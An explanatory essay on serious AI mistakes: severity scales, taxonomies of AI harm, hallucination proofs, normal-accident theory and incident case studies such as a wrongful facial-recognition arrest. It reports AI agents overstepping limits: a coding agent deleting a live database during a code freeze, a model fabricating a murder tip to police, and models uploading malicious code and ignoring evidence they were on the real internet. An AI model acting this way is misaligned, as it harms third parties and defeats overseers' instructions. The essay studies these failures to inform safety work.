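# Serious AI mistakes in the coming decades: which kinds to expect and how likely they are

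## What counts as a serious AI mistake

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work once thought to need human judgement, such as recognising faces, answering medical questions, screening loan applications or writing computer code. AI makes errors, and so do the people who build, release, buy and rely on it. A serious AI mistake, in the broad sense, is any such error that leads to serious hardship: death, injury, or the loss of liberty, livelihood, home or essential services, for one person or many. *AI Executives Believe a Serious 'Incident' Is 'Inevitable'* (Moran, 2026) reports that some of the people who run AI companies now call such mistakes inevitable. "Inevitable" can mean three different claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

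### Three meanings of "inevitable"

The mildest claim is that some serious error will happen somewhere. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a conference in September 2026 that "some degree of accidents are unavoidable with new technology", according to The News International's *Altman says AI accidents are coming* (2026). He pointed to the American aviation agencies as a model, since they investigate accidents so that the industry can learn from them. If the wrongful jailing of one person counts as serious, such an error has already happened, and the open questions are how often serious errors will happen and how bad they will get.

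A stronger claim is that a particular kind of error will happen. Mia Hoffmann of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, makes such a claim in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (2025), where she writes that "some degree of AI failure is likely inevitable" even under strong regulation and rigorous standards. By AI failure she means errors, malfunctions, declining performance and biased output, so her claim does not cover cyberattacks or fraud. Someone can be nearly sure that some serious error will occur without being sure of any particular one. Suppose that ten independent kinds of serious error each have a 30% chance of occurring in the next decade. The chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, although each kind on its own will probably not occur.

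The third claim, about catastrophe, comes from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on OpenAI's board. In a lecture in Toronto in November 2026, he told his audience that for most of them "the most likely reason they will die is because of an AI accident" (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). This ranks an AI accident above any other cause of death for those people, but its probability could still be below 50%. Christiano uses "accident" to mean something that could kill most of his audience, while Altman uses it to mean something an industry learns from.

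### The basic terms

An AI agent is a system that takes actions through software or machines rather than only answering questions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Google DeepMind, gives a hypothetical example of a mistake by an agent that runs a power grid. The agent does not know that a transmission line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line, burns it out and causes a power cut.

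Suppose the power cut reaches a hospital and a patient dies. This is an incident, meaning an event in which an AI system contributed to actual harm. Before the power cut, the worn line and the agent's lack of any record of the wear were together a hazard, meaning a condition that could lead to harm but had not yet done so. If an engineer had noticed the overload and reduced the load in time, the event would have been a near miss.

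The hospital death is also an accident, meaning harm that no person intended. An AI takeover, the risk Christiano's lecture dealt with, would count as an accident even if the AI system pursued it on purpose, as long as no human wanted it. If a saboteur had told the agent to burn out the line, the harm would be misuse, which is harm that a person deliberately causes using an AI system.

Misplaced reliance means trusting a system's output or action more than its reliability in that task warrants. For example, the grid's engineers may have stopped inspecting lines because the agent had handled routine loads well for a year. This can happen even when nothing is wrong with the agent, because people can overestimate how good it is at a task. A common cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice over other evidence, including one's own correct judgement.

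Sources draw these lines differently. Hoffmann notes that the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection of press reports that much research depends on, includes near misses as well as actual harm, so an "incident" in it may have hurt no one.

### How bad is serious?

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest recent attempt at a common scale. It reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. For each risk they knew well, the 272 experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity. The levels cover ten areas of harm, four of which appear below.

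| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Human and civil rights | Infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor inconveniences | At most brief, local disruption |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Significant to severe restrictions on thousands of people | Up to a city-wide power cut |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Major or widespread violations affecting thousands | Several towns lose services, or hospitals cannot function |
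| Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Systematic violations affecting hundreds of thousands to millions | Several cities without power, or a nationwide internet blackout |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion and above | Abolition of rights for millions across continents | Several countries without power |

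The scale has a gap, so a loss of $50 billion belongs to no level. The gap appeared when the researchers raised the minimum loss for "catastrophic" from $10 billion after a pilot, because some of the risks already cost more than that every year. The levels are also very wide, so an accident that kills 100 people and one that kills 900,000 both rank as severe. Saeri and colleagues concede that the levels may not match across columns either, since permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if organisations and governments add no new safeguards.

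The bigger problem here is that the scale measures total harm, which hides severe harm to individuals. A worker who loses both hands has suffered a "minor" harm because nobody died, and so has a family that loses a $300,000 house. A $5,000 loss ranks as negligible, though it can mean eviction for a tenant with no savings. The rights column has no level between minor inconveniences and restrictions on thousands of people, so one person's loss of liberty doesn't fit anywhere.

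A definition of serious AI mistakes can miss cases like that of Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee. The following account comes from her lawsuit, as described in ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026). A thief used a fake identity card at several banks around Fargo, North Dakota. A police investigator in neighbouring West Fargo ran the card through facial recognition software, which picked out Lipps's social media photo as a possible lead. A Fargo detective then obtained a warrant, and police arrested her in July 2025. She had never been to North Dakota, and her build, features and tattoos differed from those of the woman on the surveillance footage. She spent about six months in custody, part of it while Tennessee dealt with alleged probation violations from an unrelated matter. Bank records showing that she had been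 in Tennessee eventually cleared her. She left jail on Christmas Eve and found that she had lost her home and her car.

Lipps is asking for $10 million. If a court awarded it, the city of Fargo's loss would count as "substantial" on the Delphi scale, but her six months in jail would hardly count at all.

How severe a mistake appears also depends on what is counted as one harm. If a faulty benefits system wrongly takes $20,000 from each of 1,000 families, an analyst could record a thousand minor harms or one substantial harm of $20 million. Any statement about severity therefore has to give both how much hardship each person suffers and how many people are affected. The list of hardships at the start of this section covers only the first, and the Delphi scale mostly covers the second.

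### Four ways of sorting the harm

Researchers have also sorted AI harm by how it comes about. Four schemes are widely used, and they differ mainly because their makers were answering different questions.

Shah and colleagues want to know who the adversary is, if there is one, because defending against a hostile user takes different tools from correcting a faulty model. They describe four areas:

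- Misuse, in which a user instructs the AI system to cause harm against the developer's wishes.
- Misalignment, in which the AI system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend.
- Mistakes, in which the AI system causes such harm without knowing that it will.
- Structural risks, which arise among many people, organisations or AI systems, and which no change to one person's behaviour or to one system would have prevented.

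They add that these areas overlap and do not cover everything.

Whether a harmful output counts as misalignment or a mistake depends on whether the system "knows" the reason for it. In this sense, a system knows the reason if it lies in the system itself or in its training, even if the system could never put it into words. Engineers might detect the reason by training a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal activity. A lending model that turns down minority applicants because of their background is therefore misaligned, while a chatbot that jokes about death without knowing that the user is at a funeral has made a mistake.

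In everyday speech both are mistakes. So are the bank's decision to buy the lending model and the loan officer's failure to question it, though neither is an AI output. The paper's narrow definition affects how to read one of its conclusions, that severe harm from mistakes is much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment. The paper argues that ordinary testing and safety engineering work well when there is no adversary. That may be right, but the conclusion is little reassurance to someone in Lipps's position, because "severe" in this paper means large enough to do significant harm to humanity, and many errors that most people would call mistakes are classed as misalignment.

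The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, classifies risks by their source. It divides them into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks, such as effects on jobs and on people's ability to decide for themselves. Malfunctions include both unreliable output, such as a chatbot's wrong answer, and loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human oversight. The report covers only general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many different tasks, and only risks that arise at the frontier of what those systems can do. The 2025 edition also discussed bias and privacy, which the 2026 edition leaves out.

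Hoffmann derived her categories by tracing the chain of events that led to harm in more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database, then checked the categories against a random sample of 200. She found three intentional mechanisms: systems designed to do harm, misuse of systems designed for something else, and attacks on AI systems. The unintentional ones are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and what she calls integration harm, in which a system works as intended but does damage in the setting where it is used. Her example of integration harm is a Starbucks scheduling program that matched staff to expected customers and left workers with unpredictable hours and incomes. She notes that negligence and recklessness fall between intentional and unintentional harm, and that several mechanisms can operate in one case.

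*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a catalogue from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), collects risks from dozens of earlier classifications. The team found that no single list could hold them all, so they made two. The cause list records whether a human or an AI system brings about the harm, whether it is done on purpose, and whether it happens before or after the system goes into use. The domain list sorts the risks by subject into seven domains and 24 subdomains, which range from discrimination to the safety of AI systems themselves. In the 2025 version, 41% of the risks had an AI system as the cause and 39% had a human. These figures reflect what researchers chose to write about and do not measure how often either kind of harm occurs.

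### One case, four answers

Lipps's arrest lands in a different place in each scheme.

| Scheme | Question | Where the Lipps case falls |
|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | Who, if anyone, is the adversary? | Mistake or misalignment, depending on why the software matched her; the police errors fit nowhere |
| Bengio and colleagues | Does the harm come from malice, malfunction or widespread use? | Out of scope; otherwise closest to malfunction |
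| Hoffmann | What chain of events led to the harm? | AI failure, and probably failure of human oversight |
| Slattery and colleagues | What caused the harm, and what is it about? | AI or human cause, unintentional, after deployment; lack of robustness, or overreliance |

Which DeepMind category applies depends on why the software matched the two faces, which the lawsuit does not settle. If the faces simply looked alike, the match was a mistake, because the software had no way of knowing that Lipps was in another state. If a bias in the model produced the match, it was misalignment. It may also be that nothing malfunctioned, since a lead only suggests someone to investigate. The case is hardly a structural risk, because one officer who checked where Lipps had been could have prevented the arrest. The police work is then left without a category, though it may matter more than the match. Lacsina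 reports in *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million* that police acknowledged investigative errors.

Hoffmann has a category for such lapses in oversight, yet she classifies wrongful arrests from faulty facial recognition as AI failures. The classification matters because an AI failure calls for better software, whereas a failure of oversight calls for better-trained detectives and a rule against arresting anyone on a match alone. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years.

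A more useful sorting for judging likelihood goes by where things first went wrong, whether in the machine or among the people around it. That gives six kinds of error:

- Machine error: a system gives a wrong output or takes a wrong action in a task it was meant to do. Biased output belongs here.
- Wrong aims: a system competently pursues something its developers did not want.
- Misplaced reliance: a person trusts a system beyond its reliability in the task at hand.
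- Wrong institutional decisions: an agency or company automates a faulty rule, or puts a system to work without the checks it needs, and applies the result to many people.
- Misuse: a person causes harm on purpose, and the mistake lies with whoever made that easy.
- Spreading failure: a fault passes from one system to others that depend on it, or one shared weakness brings down many at once.

A single event can involve several of these. In Lipps's case, the match may have been a machine error, and the detective's request for a warrant looks like misplaced reliance. If the Fargo police never properly trained or supervised officers in using facial recognition, as alleged in the lawsuit, a wrong institutional decision contributed to that request.

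## Why some serious errors are expected

People who expect serious AI errors, even from careful developers, usually rely on one of three arguments. The simplest is that people use AI so often that even a tiny error rate adds up to many errors. The second rests on mathematical proofs about language models, the programs behind chatbots, which generate text by predicting which words are likely to come next. The third comes from the sociology of accidents and concerns systems too complicated for anyone to foresee how their parts will interact. Each argument depends on assumptions that hold for only some AI systems.

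### Small chances and heavy use

Exposure is the amount of use over which errors can occur, such as conversations, decisions or miles driven. Suppose each use has a probability p of an error, and an error in one use doesn't change the chance of an error in another. The chance that n uses are all free of errors is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a system makes an average of one error per million uses, the chance of at least one error in a million uses is about 63%. It is not 100% because errors occur at random, so some batches of a million uses contain two or three errors and others contain none. After three million uses, the chance is 95%. At a billion uses a day, the system would make an average of 1,000 errors a day, and a day without any is practically impossible.

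Most errors do no serious harm. But if even one in 10,000 leads to serious hardship, a system that makes about 1,000 errors a day causes a serious incident about every ten days.

Developers will presumably keep lowering p, while use keeps growing. The expected number of errors is the product of the two. If p falls tenfold while use grows a hundredfold, the expected number of errors rises tenfold, even though each use is ten times safer. To keep the chance of any error to 1% a day with a billion daily uses, developers would need to lower p to about one in 100 billion.

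A disaster that always has some chance of happening is certain to happen eventually only if the risk doesn't shrink too fast. Suppose the expected number of disasters of some kind is 0.1 this year. If that figure stays the same, the chance of at least one within 30 years is 95%. If it halves every year, the expected total over all years is 0.2, and the chance that such a disaster ever happens is only about 18%.

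The weakest assumption is that errors are independent. Copies of one model tend to give the same wrong answer to the same question, so their errors come in clusters. Suppose the 1,000 daily errors instead come in bursts of 1,000, averaging one burst a day, because a single flaw affects many users at once. About 37% of days would then pass without any error, but the bad days would be much worse. So when errors are linked, the formula overstates how often something goes wrong and doesn't show how many people a bad day affects.

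Nor can the formula supply p. Someone has to measure it for each task, or prove that it cannot be zero.

### Do language models have to make things up?

A hallucination is a false statement that a language model produces as if it were fact. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves a lower limit on how often some models hallucinate. The proof assumes that the model is calibrated, and it covers arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict, such as what a certain person had for lunch last Tuesday. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, a language model is calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability turn up about that often in real text.

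The proof uses an old statistical result: the share of facts that appear exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of how much of any further text will consist of new facts. If half the lunch reports in the training text appear only once, about half of all future lunch reports will be new to the model. A calibrated model has to give these unseen lunches about half of its probability. But it cannot tell the true ones from the far greater number of plausible false ones, so nearly everything it generates about them is false. With at least 99% probability,

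hallucination rate ≥ M − C − 300F/H − 7/√N,

where M is the share of facts that appear exactly once, C measures how badly calibrated the model is, F is the number of true facts, H is the number of plausible falsehoods, and N is the number of training documents. The last two terms are small when falsehoods vastly outnumber facts and the training text is large.

Kalai and Vempala assume that the training text has no errors, that each document contains at most one fact, and that the model writes without a question from a user. These simplifications mostly make the model's task easier, so hallucination could be more common in practice. They also assume that no unseen fact is far more probable than the rest. The limit gives no reason to expect hallucinations about arithmetic, which follows rules, or about facts that appear many times in the training text, such as the titles of published articles.

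*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". It proved that a model's error rate in generating statements is at least about twice its error rate in the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. For birthdays that never appear in the training text, a model can only guess at validity and gets about half the judgements wrong, so nearly all the birthdays it generates are wrong. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, a base model (one that has had only the first stage of training) should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays.

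*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) gives a quite different proof, based on the limits of computation. The proof takes any list of models that a computer could generate, which can include every model in existence, and numbers both the models and all possible questions. It then defines the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's, and so on, so every model is wrong at least once. If the correct answer to each question also differs from the answers of all lower-numbered models, every model is wrong on infinitely many questions.

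But the proof defines these "correct answers" only to make the models fail, and it doesn't show that anyone would ever ask such a question. Xu and colleagues do name real tasks that are too long for any practical model, such as listing every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet. There are 2ⁿ of these strings, so at n = 100 the list is also far too long for a person or an ordinary computer.

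Being wrong on infinitely many questions also need not matter in practice. A model that failed only on questions longer than a billion words would meet that description, and no user would notice. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) proves that the probability of hallucination can be made arbitrarily small, given a suitable training method, enough good data and some knowledge of how long the inputs will be. It doesn't show that enough data exists for everything people ask, and even a tiny probability could still produce many errors over a billion uses a day.

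The simplest reply to all the proofs is that a model can decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a fixed set of stored answers and a calculator would never hallucinate if it said "I don't know" to everything else. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Xu and colleagues also accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their main theorem doesn't apply to models that can consult outside sources. The theorems therefore don't prove that the chatbots people use must hallucinate.

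However, a model that declines most questions is of little use, and a refusal can do harm when someone needs to know whether to call an ambulance. To decline only when it should, a model needs a good estimate of its own reliability and training that rewards admitting doubt. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular tests of language models and found that "I don't know" earned no credit on nine of them, so a model that guesses scores higher than one that admits it is unsure. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

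One proposed remedy for hallucination is to have tests state a penalty for wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses nine points, a right one earns one point and "I don't know" earns nothing, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% sure. So hallucinations persist partly because of how developers grade models, which they could change.

Hallucinations, even frequent ones, cause serious hardship only if someone acts on them. Kalai and Vempala mention lawyers who were fined $5,000 for citing invented court cases. This was embarrassing and expensive, but nobody lost their home or liberty.

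### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argues in *Accidents, Normal* that some systems will eventually have an accident even if everyone involved does a good job. He developed this theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He calls these accidents "normal" because the system's complexity and the tight links between its parts make them unavoidable, although they may be very rare.

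Systems are prone to such accidents when they combine complex interaction with tight coupling. Complex interaction means that parts can affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot quickly understand. Tight coupling means that steps follow one another quickly, in a fixed order, and nobody can easily pause the process or substitute something else. A dam is tightly coupled, but its parts interact in simple ways. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since another teacher can take over a class. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so several small failures can combine in a way nobody expected and spread before anyone works out what is happening.

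An AI deployment can also have both properties. Imagine a hospital where one agent summarises patients' records and another orders drugs based on the summaries. The orders go back into the records, which the summarising agent rereads each morning. A laboratory changes the format of its kidney tests, and the summarising agent leaves out a result it cannot read. The ordering agent treats the missing result as normal and orders a full dose. The next morning, the summarising agent finds the full dose in the record and writes that the patient's kidneys are healthy.

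Either fault alone would be easy to handle. Together they produce a false statement that appears to have two sources, which is a complex interaction. If a machine dispenses each order within a minute, the system is also tightly coupled. The hospital could loosen the coupling by having a pharmacist approve every first dose, and simplify the system by sending test results directly to the ordering agent.

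The same hospital might use a chatbot to draft letters that a clerk reads before mailing. Perrow's theory gives little reason to worry about that chatbot, even if it runs on the same model as the agents. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes, applying the theory to a particular deployment requires describing the interactions in it, so saying that AI is complicated is not enough.

There are still general reasons to expect the theory to fit many AI systems. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, report an argument by the researcher Matthijs Maas that AI is prone to normal accidents because it is opaque and fast, and because its designers have goals besides safety and compete with one another. For example, interactions among trading programs that each worked as intended helped cause the brief stock market crash of May 2010, according to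 *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024). *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) makes the broader point that accidents can occur even when every component meets its specification. If so, a hospital could test each of its agents separately, find nothing wrong and still have the accident.

Perrow's theory, however, gives no probabilities and claims less than its reputation suggests. Perrow regards normal accidents as far rarer than preventable failures of single components, and he considers even Chernobyl and Bhopal avoidable. An accident also needs bad luck to become a catastrophe, such as an unfavorable wind and a crowd nearby. He cites a US government count of 17 chemical releases in 20 years that had Bhopal's catastrophic potential but lacked the other conditions.

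Perrow's *Normal Accidents* argues that extra warnings and safeguards add complexity and so may create new kinds of accident. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) agrees about backup devices but replies that engineers can also remove a hazard altogether, simplify the design or loosen the links between parts, and that these changes often reduce complexity. This seems right, so the accidents Perrow calls inevitable are inevitable only as long as people keep the design. They may well keep it, since tight links between parts usually save time and money.

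### Organisations that seldom fail

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and their colleagues started from the opposite observation, that some organisations run dangerous technology for years with very few serious accidents. They studied these high-reliability organisations, including aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electricity grids. They found that leaders gave safety as much weight as performance, staff at every level could act on a danger, and everyone studied near misses. The organisations also kept backups for people and equipment.

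Dulac and colleagues doubt that these cases refute Perrow. They argue that air traffic control is safe because it is loosely coupled. Controllers keep aircraft far apart, which leaves time to correct a mistake. They also quote La Porte's own description of staff who know "almost everything technical about what they are doing".

That description does not fit AI. Gabriel and colleagues explain that a trained model works by rules it has learned, not rules people wrote, and that these rules are stored in millions or billions of numbers that engineers cannot simply read. An AI company that copied an aircraft carrier's safety drills would still not understand its models as well as the crew understands the carrier.

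The political scientist Scott Sagan compared Perrow's theory with high-reliability theory using accidents and close calls, many of them previously secret, in the American nuclear weapons system. According to Perrow, who is not a neutral judge of his own theory, high-reliability theory did worse. In *Limits of safety*, Sagan gives three reasons why safety has limits in such organisations: backup devices often share a hidden weakness, failures spread quickly, and people's loyalty to their own group keeps them from learning from accidents. But none of the close calls ended in a nuclear explosion, so the same history could count as evidence that the safeguards worked, or that the country was lucky.

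Both theories may be right at different times. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, describe how a reliable organisation can slowly become less reliable. When nothing goes wrong for years, staff begin to skip steps that seem unnecessary. Then an unusual event requires close coordination, which they can no longer manage. Williams and Yampolskiy also relay the objection that an accident's inevitability has no practical importance if the accident is certain only over a period much longer than the system will be in use.

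In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue that AI developers are subject to the same drift, based on the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. These cases make the danger believable but cannot show how often drift ends in disaster, because they leave out organisations that drifted without one. Perrow makes the same criticism of accident investigations, which rarely look at plants that had the same faults but no accident.

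The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich applies this research to AI in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018). He argues that an AI system and the people around it should be judged together, and that nobody should use AI where those people cannot be highly reliable. His example is the South Wales police, whose facial recognition software found 234 people with outstanding warrants at 15 public events but also raised 2,451 false alarms, so about 91% of its alarms were wrong. Dietterich thinks the police could still use it safely if someone carefully checked every alarm. But an officer using it through a body camera has no time to check when facing a possibly armed suspect, so an error would be far more likely to get someone killed, even if the software's error rate were the same.

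### Are severe AI mistakes unlikely?

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that mistakes, which they define narrowly as harm the system causes unknowingly, are much less likely than misuse or misalignment to harm humanity severely.

Shah and colleagues argue that where attacks are possible, people already need defences that can withstand a deliberate attacker, and these should stop honest mistakes too. Elsewhere, they say, testing and other safety engineering have made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and should work about as well for AI if people keep using them. They allow two exceptions. An AI system doing research might invent a dangerous technology without realising what the technology can do, and military rivalry might push armed forces to use AI despite the risks. Their remedies include keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes, releasing it in stages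 and using "shields", which check that an action is safe before the system carries it out.

The premise about attackers is only partly convincing. The agent described in the previous section, which burned out a transmission line, had permission to control the grid, so intruder detection would not have stopped it, though a fixed limit on the load would have.

It is also uncertain whether ordinary safety engineering carries over to AI. Gabriel and colleagues, most of whom also worked at Google, write that software safety methods are not enough because they are designed for programs whose rules people wrote. A trained model is fragile and complicated to fix, and engineers find it hard to tell whether their tests have covered everything. This is less of a problem for shields, which check what the model is about to do, regardless of why. But someone still has to know which actions are dangerous.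 A shield that checked only for the standard maximum dose would have passed the hospital's order.

The condition that people continue to take precautions may be the least reliable part, because drift weakens those precautions and companies face the same kind of competition that Shah and colleagues worry about in armed forces. The comparison with human mistakes also falls short because people work slowly and mostly make their own separate errors, whereas one model can repeat an error in thousands of places before anyone notices.

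Still, the argument is fairly strong for harm to humanity as a whole, because there are few situations in which a handful of honest errors could cause it, and governments could keep AI out of most of them. It is much less reassuring about an accident that kills 20 people. Shah and colleagues concede that severe harm from human mistakes is so rare partly because they set the bar for "severe" very high, and human mistakes kill smaller numbers of people every day.

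### From errors to catastrophes

Small errors become frequent when people use AI heavily and its error rate is above zero. We should also expect some serious ones, because people already use AI in policing and medicine, where an error that nobody catches can put someone in jail or kill them.

A catastrophe requires much more to go wrong, and its likelihood depends on numbers missing from these arguments. Suppose a catastrophe requires an error in a dangerous setting and the failure of three safeguards, each of which fails once in 100 times. If 1,000 such errors occur each day and the safeguards fail independently, we should expect a catastrophe about every three years. With one such error a year, we should expect one about every million years. But if the safeguards share a weakness and always fail together, one error a year is enough to cause a catastrophe about once a century.

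## Wrong outputs and wrong actions

A system can make a machine error without any bad aim, and often it doesn't detect that anything is wrong. The harm may depend on a fact that was in neither its input nor its training. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) adapt methods that aviation investigators use to study human error in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*. They look for the mistake in what the agent observed, how it interpreted that, what it decided and how it carried out the decision. Then they ask what in the agent's design or surroundings made the mistake likely.

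### False statements

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot how long she has to answer an eviction notice. The limit where she lives is five days, but the chatbot answers "ten days" because most of its training text concerns places with longer limits. She files on the eighth day, after the court has ruled against her, and loses her home. The wrong answer reads like a right one because the model produces both the same way. The proofs about hallucination concern arbitrary facts like this one.

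The usual safeguard is to have the chatbot look up the rule and show its source. This helps if the model would otherwise have answered from memory, but it fails if the search returns a neighbouring state's rule or the model misreports the right page. In a copyright lawsuit against Anthropic, the company's model Claude had the correct link to an article but gave the wrong authors and title, and a review missed the error, according to The Decoder. A person can catch such errors by opening the link, but the tenant may not know enough to notice that the page is about another state.

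### Unfamiliar input

A test measures a model's accuracy only on inputs like the ones in the test. Suppose a hospital's program for finding fractures is wrong on 1% of ordinary X-rays but on 40% of images from a new type of scanner. If 2% of the images come from that scanner, the overall error rate is 1.8%, which looks fine, although nearly half of the errors come from those few images. At a clinic that takes 30% of its images with the new scanner, the same program has an error rate of 12.7%.

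The program may give no warning. If its only possible outputs are "fracture" and "no fracture", their probabilities must add up to 100%, even for an image unlike anything in its training. It can therefore give the wrong answer a probability of 97%.

One safeguard is a second program that measures how much each new image differs from the training images and sends the unusual ones to a radiologist. It would probably catch the new scanner if the images look different. But it can miss an ordinary-looking input whose meaning has changed. A blood sugar reading of 20 is dangerously high in the units British hospitals use and dangerously low in American ones. If a model trained on British records receives American readings without their units, it may recommend insulin to a patient whom insulin could kill. The number 20 appears often in the training data, so a check for unusual inputs would not flag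 it. A stricter check would flag more cases, but it would also send more ordinary ones to staff, who may then switch it off.

People are also poor at guessing which inputs a model will get wrong. Bengio and colleagues call the abilities of AI systems "jagged". In February 2026 they reported that leading systems could answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science but still struggled to count the objects in a picture. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a system that gets a difficult diagnosis right will also get easier ones right.

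### Wrong tool calls

An agent acts through tools, such as a web browser, a bank account or a program that runs commands on a computer. The model writes a request, and the software around it passes the request to the tool, which carries it out. The tool usually checks that the request is correctly formatted and that the agent has permission, but not whether the action is sensible.

Ezell and colleagues list several ways an AI agent's use of tools can go wrong. The agent may have more access than its task requires. A tool may be out of date or unavailable. For example, a customer service agent that cannot reach someone's order history may give generic advice. The agent may also see only part of a tool's output, and leave a bug in place because it never received the error message. In 2024, an agent with access to a user's machine changed the system in ways nobody intended and left the computer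 unusable.

The best-known accident of this type happened in July 2025 on Replit, an online service for building software. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, describe it briefly:

1. A user gave a coding agent a programming task.
2. A code freeze was in force, meaning a period in which nobody may change the software, and the agent had repeated instructions not to make changes.
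3. The agent could still run commands without approval for each one.
4. It issued several commands with serious consequences and deleted a live database.

The agent had been instructed to observe the freeze, but evidently it could still delete things. If it lost track of the instruction, this was a plain machine error. If it was aware of the instruction and went ahead anyway, the case belongs with those of agents that knowingly break rules.

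A company can withdraw an agent's access during a freeze, and this works even if the agent ignores every instruction. It doesn't help when the task requires that access, such as cleaning up a database. A person could approve each deletion, but the approval screen may show the command without making clear that it will run on the live database. Backups can restore lost data, but they can't reverse a payment or recall an email.

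### Tests that reached the real world

On 18 July 2026, a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. The main account is Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

1. Anthropic gave Claude Haiku 4.5 randomly selected webpages and asked it to come up with example tasks for them and carry them out.
2. One of the pages belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the police collect tips about open cases.
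3. The model filled in the tip form for a real murder. Sinkewicz (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI fabricates eyewitness account, submits false murder tip*, reports that it made up an eyewitness account.
4. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police.
5. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the test.

No one was hurt, so this was a near miss. The task asked the model to invent something, which would have been harmless on a practice form. If the tip had reached a detective and described a real person, it could have led to a wrongful arrest like Angela Lipps's.

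The safeguard that worked was the police's spam filter, which Anthropic could not have counted on. A rule against submitting forms would be more reliable, although Fortune also reports a separate test in which a Claude model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before doing so. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This removes the hazard from those tests whatever the model does, but it does not help customers whose agents need the web.

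Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the impact of the cases it covers as minimal and less severe than that of a group of accidents in the company's cybersecurity tests. In those tests, Anthropic told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. The model Claude Mythos 5 wrote a malicious software package and uploaded it to PyPI, the public library from which programmers download Python code. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company that automatically installs new packages to check them for malware, and the code stole login details after it was installed there.

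According to the AI Incident Database, the fictional target in another of these tests had the same web address as a real company. An agent that relied only on its instructions would have been wrong about where it was, and even a perfectly executed attack on the "fictional" company would have hit a real one. But the false instructions do not fully explain what happened. Anthropic found that its models tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet, and that they were willing to take harmful actions to complete a task. That willingness is closer to a wrong aim than to a machine error.

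These accidents were also hard to detect. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found three of them by searching about 141,000 records of test runs. The search missed a fourth, from January 2026, which turned up only in August. A wider search of about 481 million records found no others as severe.

### Errors passed between agents

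When several agents share a job, one agent's output becomes another's input. Suppose a doctor writes that a patient "may be able to return to work in March if the operation succeeds". An insurer's first agent summarises this as "able to return to work in March". A second agent, which sees only the summary, ends the patient's disability payments on 1 March, and a third writes to tell him so. The operation fails, and he has no income. The second and third agents acted correctly on the information they had.

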